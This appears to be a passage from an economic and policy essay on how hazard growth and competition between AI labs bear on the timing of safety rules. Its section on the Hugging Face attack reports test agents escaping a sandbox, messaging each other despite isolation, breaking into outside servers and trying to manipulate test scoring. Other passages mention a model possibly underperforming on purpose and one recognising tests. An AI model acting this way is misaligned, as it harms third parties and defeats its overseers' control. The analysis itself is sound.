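A complete pause in development removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. When the pause ends, the postponed steps are still to come.

Some economists go further and argue that faster progress is usually safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts from a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous period before that. If it never does, catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. Stopping for good at a level with some hazard is the worst choice, because even a small hazard leads to catastrophe if it lasts forever.

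The argument assumes that safety measures speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks with calendar time, as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows more slowly than linearly, the total hazard is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows faster, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. Laws, audits and the training of inspectors probably do depend partly on calendar time, since legislatures don't meet more often when models improve faster. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that harms may be harder to mitigate once a technology is widely used, which is another reason to want the time early. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high, though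 a rate could still be too fast.

Delaying the technology also prolongs exposure to unrelated dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a single step and asteroids as a state risk. Postponing the step gives researchers more time to prepare, but state risks accumulate in the meantime.

While a requirement is delayed, developers keep their pace, so the steps arrive on schedule and the months of use add up as before, but without whatever protection the requirement would have given.

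### A hazard that doubles every four months

Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability that the harm has happened by then is 1 − e^(−H). With a constant hazard of 0.1% a month, H after 24 months is 0.024 and the probability is about 2.4%. If the hazard starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months

H = h₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

If the hazard rate starts at the same 0.1% a month but doubles every four months, it reaches 6.4% a month after 24 months. H is then 0.364, and the probability is about 30%.

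| Monthly hazard, starting at 0.1% | Chance of harm in the first year | Chance of harm in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Doubles every 12 months | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Doubles every 8 months | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 4.0% | 30.5% |

The first-year figures are close, so an observer who saw no harm that year would learn little about which row was right. In the bottom row, nearly all the danger comes in the second year.

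Suppose a hazard doubles every four months and a duty would remove a fifth of it. If the duty applies from the start, the probability of harm within two years falls from 30.5% to 25.2%. If it starts a year late, the probability is 25.8%, only 0.6 percentage points higher. A second year's delay adds another 4.7 points. A growing hazard is therefore a weak reason to have the duty in force today, but a strong reason to have it working before the second year. If a regulator needs a year to set it up, the legislature still has to act at the beginning.

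Gan's main scenario is much steeper. It follows the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in putting the chance of catastrophe at 75% during an 18-month run from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The hazard rate rises about 250-fold, doubling every two and a quarter months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan warns that these numbers are not estimates. He also cites lower probabilities of catastrophe, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

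The doubling in the table is also an assumption. Nobody has measured how fast the danger from AI is growing, or established that it is growing exponentially. Researchers have measured growth in some capabilities, and four months is a common estimate of how long one of those measures takes to double, but the danger may not double at the same rate.

### What measured capability says about danger

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. The post predicted that growth would slow again within a year or two.

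METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and also reports in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continue to improve exponentially on some tasks but do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

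Results from real work are also less dramatic than the trend line. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters who extend METR's line greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. Still, the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so task length at the same success rate at least doubled in seven months.

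Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how fast danger grows. METR wrote in its 2025 post about the original paper that it was unclear how its measure corresponded to real-world impact. Lewis (2026) argues more fundamentally in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, so a doubling on one scale may be a small or an enormous change in what a model can do. For example, if a particular break-in takes ten hours of skilled work, an increase in the horizon from one hour to two matters little, but an increase from eight to sixteen matters a great deal.

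The 50% success rate used for METR's horizon can also mislead, because it may overstate how useful a model is to an employer and understate how useful it is to a criminal. An employer who relies on an agent needs it to succeed nearly every time, whereas an attacker can often keep trying. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. The danger also depends on who has access to the model, whether they want to cause harm, and how well the targets defend themselves.

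Developers' own risk ratings come closer to measuring danger. The commentator Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and was the first model the company had released to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These ratings show that a model has crossed a threshold, but they do not estimate how often anyone will be harmed as a result.

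### The Hugging Face attack and other escapes

The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence, because AI agents reached real systems that their developers had not authorised them to enter. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well agents find and exploit software flaws, mainly on an internal research model with reduced safeguards. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction of what followed. The agents got out of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and used an outside system as a base. They then exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software. One exposed files containing passwords and other credentials, and the other let the agents run their own code on a live server.

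Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and the activity inside its systems lasted roughly two and a half days. Its investigators believe the agents guessed that the platform might hold solutions to the test and went looking for them. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), METR investigated and estimated that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to manipulate the test's scoring. These findings are uncertain because the logs were huge and incomplete, and METR used other AI agents to help read them.

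California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and discovered the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

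The count of 80 incidents is not enough on its own to calculate a hazard rate. An incident can be anything from a brief visit to an outside website to a break-in, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many test runs produced the 80. The count could rise because OpenAI ran more tests or searched its logs more carefully, even if no single run became more dangerous. Similarly, Exame says that measuring such failures helps people build protections but does not produce a rate for a future catastrophe.

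The incidents show that some of the hazard arises before a model is released. The July attack came from an unreleased model during testing, so it is closer to a step hazard than to the state hazard of a product in use. A duty that begins at release would have come too late. California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit summaries of internal-use risks to the state, but its transparency reports are due only at release.

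### Weak results and better defences

The evidence of growing danger is less clear in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Inconclusive tests are weak evidence that the models would help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial, found no significant advantage in the laboratory for novices who could use language models, although the models it tested are now old. Progress since then has been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion did slightly worse than their predecessors on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and Zvi wondered whether they were deliberately underperforming.

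Defences also improve, sometimes because of the same capabilities. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. This makes Firefox's users safer if Mozilla, the browser's maker, repairs the flaws before attackers find them. Developers have also put more effort into safety. At OpenAI, recorded working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and much of the growth came after the Hugging Face attack.

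This effort seems to have had some effect. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, according to the complaint, whereas in July it had learned of the attack from the victim. But nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for two more hours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test based on the July attack, an older model went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and the new one in none. OpenAI was testing its own product, however, and Zvi notes that GPT-6 Astra often recognised when it was being tested, so its good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

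A hazard that doubles every four months grows by 19% a month, so safety work would have to remove about 16% of it every month to hold it steady. Gan's scenario assumes that research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% a month. At that rate, the doubling time would lengthen from four months to about eight, and the two-year probability would fall from 30% to about 8%. Gan chose the 8.3% to match one of the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Even so, the calculation shows that safety work can greatly reduce the risk even if the hazard keeps growing.

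### The double effect of visible capability

While a legislature waits, public demonstrations and accidents give regulators better evidence of what AI can do. But they also show investors and customers what the technology is worth, which raises the value of winning the race and gives companies more money to oppose rules.

The evidence improved in 2026. The Hugging Face attack led to a technical report from OpenAI, an outside investigation by METR and a state lawsuit. OpenAI began publishing measurements of how much AI speeds up its research, and argued that governments should require all laboratories to do the same. But companies still control much of the most useful information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because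 the information could help other developers move faster. The secrets behind AI become more valuable as AI does, so the public may learn less about a capability when it matters most.

California's financial stake in the AI industry had also grown by the time it sued OpenAI. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This investment helped turn the state's budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus, so the industry now helps pay for California's public services.

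Users have also become more dependent. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. OpenAI makes these agents, so its researchers' answers may not be typical of other users.

As the Collingridge dilemma implies, such dependence raises C in the break-even test. Suppose a rule takes a model offline for a month, and each user loses $10 of value. The cost is $100 million with 10 million users and $1 billion with 100 million. If the harm the rule is expected to prevent also grows tenfold, the result of the test doesn't change, but ten times as much money is at stake and many more people have a reason to object.

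Both effects were visible in the months after the July attack. OpenAI paused some of its training. It also abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. AI executives jointly called for slower research. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote a second essay on what he thought AI legislation should contain.

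California alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation and answered its subpoenas with little more than public material. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, did not see the attack on his company as a sign of worse to come. Exame reports that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero and defended openly available models. OpenAI went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra, which was rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, and by December Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

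The penalties California is seeking are small compared with these stakes. The state is suing under its general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, and asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The state has also asked for an injunction, which could cost OpenAI far more if it restricted how the company tests its models while rivals carried on as before.

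## How competition changes the price of safety

If a requirement delays every frontier developer by a month, customers get each new model a month later, but the developers finish in the same order and divide much the same sales. If only one developer slows down, it may permanently lose customers, staff and investors to the others. Its rivals gain what it loses, so a precaution that costs the industry almost nothing can be very expensive for a firm that adopts it alone. Competitive pressure is how much a developer's chance of winning falls when it spends more on safety and its rivals do not.

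### A race between two firms

Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If both are careful or both cut safety, each wins half the time. If only one cuts safety, it wins 60% of the time. A disaster costs each firm 100, whoever causes it. The probability of a disaster is 2% if both are careful, 6% if one cuts safety and 10% if both do. A firm's payoff is its expected prize minus its expected loss from disaster. The table gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's.

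| | B is careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 48, 48 | 34, 54 |
| A cuts safety | 54, 34 | 40, 40 |

If B is careful, A gets 48 by being careful and 54 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 34 by being careful and 40 by cutting. Either way, A gets 6 more by cutting, and the same is true for B. So both cut and get 40 each, although they would each get 48 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

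When a firm cuts safety, its expected prize rises by 10 and its expected loss from disaster rises by 4. Its rival loses 10 in expected prize and 4 in added risk, a total of 14. The first firm's gain in expected prize equals its rival's loss, so the two firms together lose 8 from the added risk.

If a common rule makes both firms careful, each has a one-half chance of winning, so neither is at a disadvantage, and each firm's payoff rises from 40 to 48. Both would gain even if complying cost each of them 7. Without a rule, a firm with a careless rival would lose 6 by being careful, even if the precautions were free.

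The rule has to be enforced, because a firm that has promised to be careful still gains 6% of the prize's value by breaking its promise. An expected penalty larger than that gain would make breaking the promise unprofitable. If the prize were worth $10 billion, the expected penalty would have to exceed $600 million, but California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53.

The result depends on how much a firm gains by cutting safety and how much a disaster would cost it. If a firm that cut safety alone won only 53% of the time, it would get 47 instead of 48, and both firms would stay careful without any rule. Cutting safety alone benefits a firm only if it raises the firm's chance of winning by more than four percentage points. A larger disaster can also restore caution. If it cost each firm more than 250, the four points of added risk would outweigh the 10 points of prize. Harm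 to everyone else has no such effect, since a disaster that also cost the public 10,000 would leave every number in the table unchanged.

### The original model and the effect of information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI, and much of the later work draws on this model. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. It then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where the "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing.

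Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ/(e × n)

with complete safety if μ is at least e × n. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it down to zero.

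The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For the two teams with e = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader that sees a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead.

Later models differ on whether revealing capabilities raises the risk, which matters because the American state laws rely on disclosure. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a model in which revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost certainly win it by cutting corners. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. SB 53 does not make developers reveal how close they are to their next advance, so the 2013 result is a weak argument against it.

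### More firms, larger prizes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually increase the danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

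Dziuda argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a disaster in which each firm loses 100, whatever firm A does. If A stays out, it expects to lose 60. If it races and wins half the time, the expected gain from winning reduces its expected loss to 10.

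The difference is 50 however large the disaster is, because the same expected loss appears on both sides. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that neither the prospect of a larger catastrophe nor a smaller "warning shot" will stop a race in which the winner takes everything. The argument holds only if one firm's restraint does not reduce the danger. In the two-firm example, restraint reduces it by four percentage points, so a large enough potential disaster makes both firms careful. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the expected loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, when the rival's acceleration is not yet a given.

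Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far apart the industry's and a single laboratory's views of a delay might be. The paper adds rival laboratories to the model of state hazard and step hazard. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all of them, and an earlier arrival improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

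N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly arriving early is linked to winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it adds. The other term is the chance of taking the prize from rivals. If the laboratories follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, both effects disappear and the hurdle is r.

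With three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the racing hurdle is about 8.3% and the common hurdle is 0.25%. A racing laboratory would therefore refuse a one-month delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by 5%, even though that reduction is twenty times the common hurdle.

| Gan's scenario | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
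|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 | 53% |
| Four laboratories racing | 15 | 81% |
| Three laboratories, prize independent of speed | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would go at that speed. The 8.3% is therefore how strong the contest must be if the scenario holds. The effect of extra laboratories also depends on how much hazard each is assumed to add. If each brings its own full hazard, the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations, but individual laboratories may race less hard.

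The models also differ on what happens when one firm slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down slightly if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory otherwise has at stake, and speed up slightly if it is worth less. Even when rivals slow down, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them.

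### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

Competition can also make firms too slow to release products. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product now and testing it privately first. Either product may be unsafe, and if one is, the other is more likely to be. A firm that releases first keeps a larger share of the market. Release also reveals whether the product is safe, and an unsafe one can be withdrawn.

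If private testing is accurate, two competing firms learn nothing more by releasing early and would jointly do best to wait. Each may still release early to keep the other from taking the market. In some cases there are two equilibria, one where both firms wait and one where both rush, and a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to. If private testing is poor and the two products share flaws, each firm may prefer to let its rival find out what goes wrong. Fewer firms then release early than would be jointly best.

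Choi and colleagues suggest setting liability so that a firm's share of any harm equals its share of the product's total benefit. If a product earns the firm 100 and gives its users another 200, the firm should pay a third of any harm. For a firm without rivals, this rule aligns private and social incentives. With two firms, it aligns only their joint interest with society's. Each still wants to be first, so Choi and colleagues think direct regulation of risk may be justified. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm, which is unrealistic for an AI model that anyone can download.

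Jensen and colleagues study how the price of computing power affects the race. Each firm divides its computing power between performance and safety. The safety tax depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a firm multiplies both uses of computing by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

c^(α − θβ)

where α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra computing. With α and β both 0.5, doubling the computing lowers those odds by 16% if θ is 1.5, and raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5. For identical firms, dearer computing makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety responds to computing than about how performance does.

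The safety tax may be small or even negative where the market rewards only safe products. Few people would buy a self-driving car that usually drove well but often crashed. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous, because firms that are behind may give up safety to catch up. In this model, a modest subsidy can make a disaster more likely, while a subsidy large enough that no other firm can catch the leader makes one very unlikely.

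### Customers who pay for safety and rules that backfire

In other markets, competition raises spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agency money and damage its reputation. An agency that prevents them has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The developer may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit.

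Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The two kinds of model differ mostly in who notices and bears the harm. A travel agency hears about a bad answer from its own customer, but a customer who buys a coding assistant gains little from the developer's precautions against biological weapons and cannot compare them with another developer's.

A weak rule can make a product less safe than no rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model, for example for hospitals. Suppose that without a rule the developer brings safety to level 4 and the specialist raises it to 6. A rule then requires the specialist to reach at least 5. The developer can now stop at 2, because the specialist has to make up the difference to sell the product at all. The specialist stops at 5,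 and the product is less safe than before. (The levels are invented to show the mechanism.)

In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule can backfire only if it requires no more safety than the market already provides, and never if it covers the general-purpose developer alone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover the developer. Stronger standards for both companies in the model can raise safety and leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without fearing that the other will do less. Tsoy finds no backfiring in a model with several competing businesses and bargaining over fees, and attributes the earlier result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions. The possibility of backfiring is a reason to be careful about whom a rule covers, but nobody has yet shown that it happens in practice.

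In Gan's model, laboratories respond to a safety rule by racing faster, which offsets part of the rule's benefit even when it covers all of them. Requiring every laboratory to raise the share of computing it spends on safety from 5% to 25% would still lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit their speed. In the model, it may reduce risk but does not slow the race.

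### What people do in a race experiment

Nearly all of this is theory, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the theory on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which advanced them one step, and Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

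Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the clearest pattern was imitation. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round.

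The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Being ahead reduced Unsafe choices after both players had chosen Safe, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas the race models concern a disaster that hurts everyone. The imitation result is still relevant to companies, because it suggests that people in a race watch their rivals' conduct more closely than the stated risk.

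### What AI companies did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made their safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

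Race models predict this conduct. In the two-firm example, if one firm cuts safety, its rival gets 34 if it has promised to be careful whatever happens, and 40 if it has reserved the right to do the same.

The pauses of 2026 fit this account less well. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. When another OpenAI agent escaped in September, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not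 reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

A firm in the two-firm example would never do this, because being careful always costs it 6. One explanation is that the company responsible for an accident pays much of the cost itself. OpenAI faces a lawsuit from California, and customers may not trust an agent that exceeds its instructions. If a firm that cut safety lost another 7 through lawsuits and reduced trust, both firms would be careful.

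Another explanation is that the race has many rounds. Suppose each firm stays careful until the other cuts safety, and then cuts it in every later round. A firm that cuts first gains 6 once and loses 8 in each round after that, so staying careful is better if the chance of another round is above about 43%. This cooperation requires firms to see what their rivals are doing, and it breaks down if they believe the next round will decide everything.

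The pauses may also have been too short to matter much. In Gan's contest, falling one month behind two equal rivals lowers a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 32%. The pauses whose length is known lasted a few weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra afterwards. Tan's prediction that a warning shot would not deter developers was wrong about their first reaction but may still be right about the race as a whole. A developer that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would be much stronger evidence against the race models.

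### Foreign and open-weight rivals

A common objection to domestic rules is that they bind only domestic firms. If firm A must be careful and a foreign firm B cuts safety, their payoffs are 34 and 54, compared with 40 each without the rule. The rule lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 6%, but moves 10 points of expected prize abroad. By these numbers, A's country gains only if a disaster would harm it by more than 250 points, or two and a half times the prize. People who regard losing the lead as a security disaster in itself will value the prize very highly and so reject the rule.

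Some rules use up more of the lead than others. Writing a safety framework and reporting incidents should hardly slow a developer that spends billions on a model. In Gan's contest, falling two months behind two equal rivals lowers a laboratory's chance of winning from 33% to 30%, and falling a year behind lowers it to 17%. The objection is therefore much stronger against long mandatory delays than against the disclosure duties the states have adopted.

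Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. That idea assumes that a lead will last, that the rules substantially slow innovation, and that the lead would provide more security than the abandoned safeguards, and Abiri disputes all three assumptions. On the first, the article reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its safeguards would gain only a brief advantage.

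More recent scores show a wider gap. In late September 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, 58 points on its index. According to SiliconANGLE, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two other Chinese models with 45 and 44. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Xiaomi's claimed score is 20% below Claude's. Abiri used a different measure, so the two percentages do not show how fast the gap grew, and neither gives the lead in months.

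The size of the gap can also be used to argue for or against delay. A lead of only weeks over foreign developers is worth little, as Abiri argues, but even a short delay could lose it. If foreign developers are a year behind, American developers can spend several months on safety work without losing the lead, but the lead is worth more to those who want to protect it. Anthropic's new policy follows the same reasoning by making a pause depend on having a significant lead.

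Abiri's claim that good rules help innovation is weaker than the security argument. Much of the research behind the claim concerns environmental regulation, and a finding that pollution rules had small effects on competitiveness may not hold for a rule that delays an AI model. The security argument is that a country's own companies can also cause a cyberattack or lose control of an agent, and winning the race does not protect the country from that.

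Open-weight models limit what a domestic rule can achieve. If a foreign open-weight model reaches a dangerous capability a year after an American one, safeguards on the American model prevent misuse for about a year. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare for an attack, but the break-even test has to count only one year of benefit.

Gan describes an extreme case in which openness slows the race. If every laboratory published all its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would choose the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish some findings late, keep others private, and can release a model's weights without explaining how they trained it.

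### Fixed costs and the interests of large developers

Many compliance costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million, which was 0.07% of the investment in the largest models, would be 7% for a newcomer investing €20 million. A rule with the same duties for everyone could therefore protect established developers from competition, which would leave customers with higher prices and fewer choices.

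Legislators have mostly responded with thresholds. SB 53, for example, exempts a newcomer from the main duties until the company's revenue passes a set level. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) analyses a market of this kind, in which only the established company must meet a safety constraint, and finds that the trade-off between safety and performance can make entry easier.

Exempting newcomers has a drawback too. A capable developer below the threshold is in the position of the firm that cuts safety alone and gets 54, and firms above the threshold face the competitive pressure that the rule was supposed to remove. This matters more the closer small developers are to the frontier. The race models even imply that keeping some firms out would reduce the risk, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. But their model concerns speed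 and safety, and a government relying on it would also have to consider what a handful of companies could do with so much economic and political power.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and in September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Critics suspect that large developers ask for regulation to keep others out. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. In the two-firm example, each firm gains 8 from such a rule even though there is no newcomer to exclude, so a company's support for a rule could come from either motive.

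Firms can also gain from a rule that costs their existing rivals more. Anthropic has said that SB 53 largely matched its existing practice, so a less careful competitor would have to spend more to comply. Anthropic would benefit from that difference, and so would the public if the precautions worked. A better test of a company's motives is whether it also supports requirements that go beyond its current practice, such as an outside audit that could delay its next release.

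## Acting early or waiting for evidence

A duty that fails the break-even test this year may still be worth imposing now, because the legislature may no longer be able to act by the time the danger is shown to be real. But if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the legislature may be unable to repeal the rule. The choice therefore depends largely on whether it would be easier to repeal an unnecessary rule or to pass a necessary one late.

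### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until the people who make it know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). In their problem, a society can preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much the preserved land will be worth in the future. If the society develops the land now, it can do nothing with what it learns later. If it waits, it can choose with better information. Let B₀ be the future benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the future benefit of developing it. With E for the expected value,

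option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

The first term is the expected result of choosing after learning the truth, and the second is the result of the best choice made without learning it. The difference is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore new information. It does not depend on a dislike of risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the activity somewhat.

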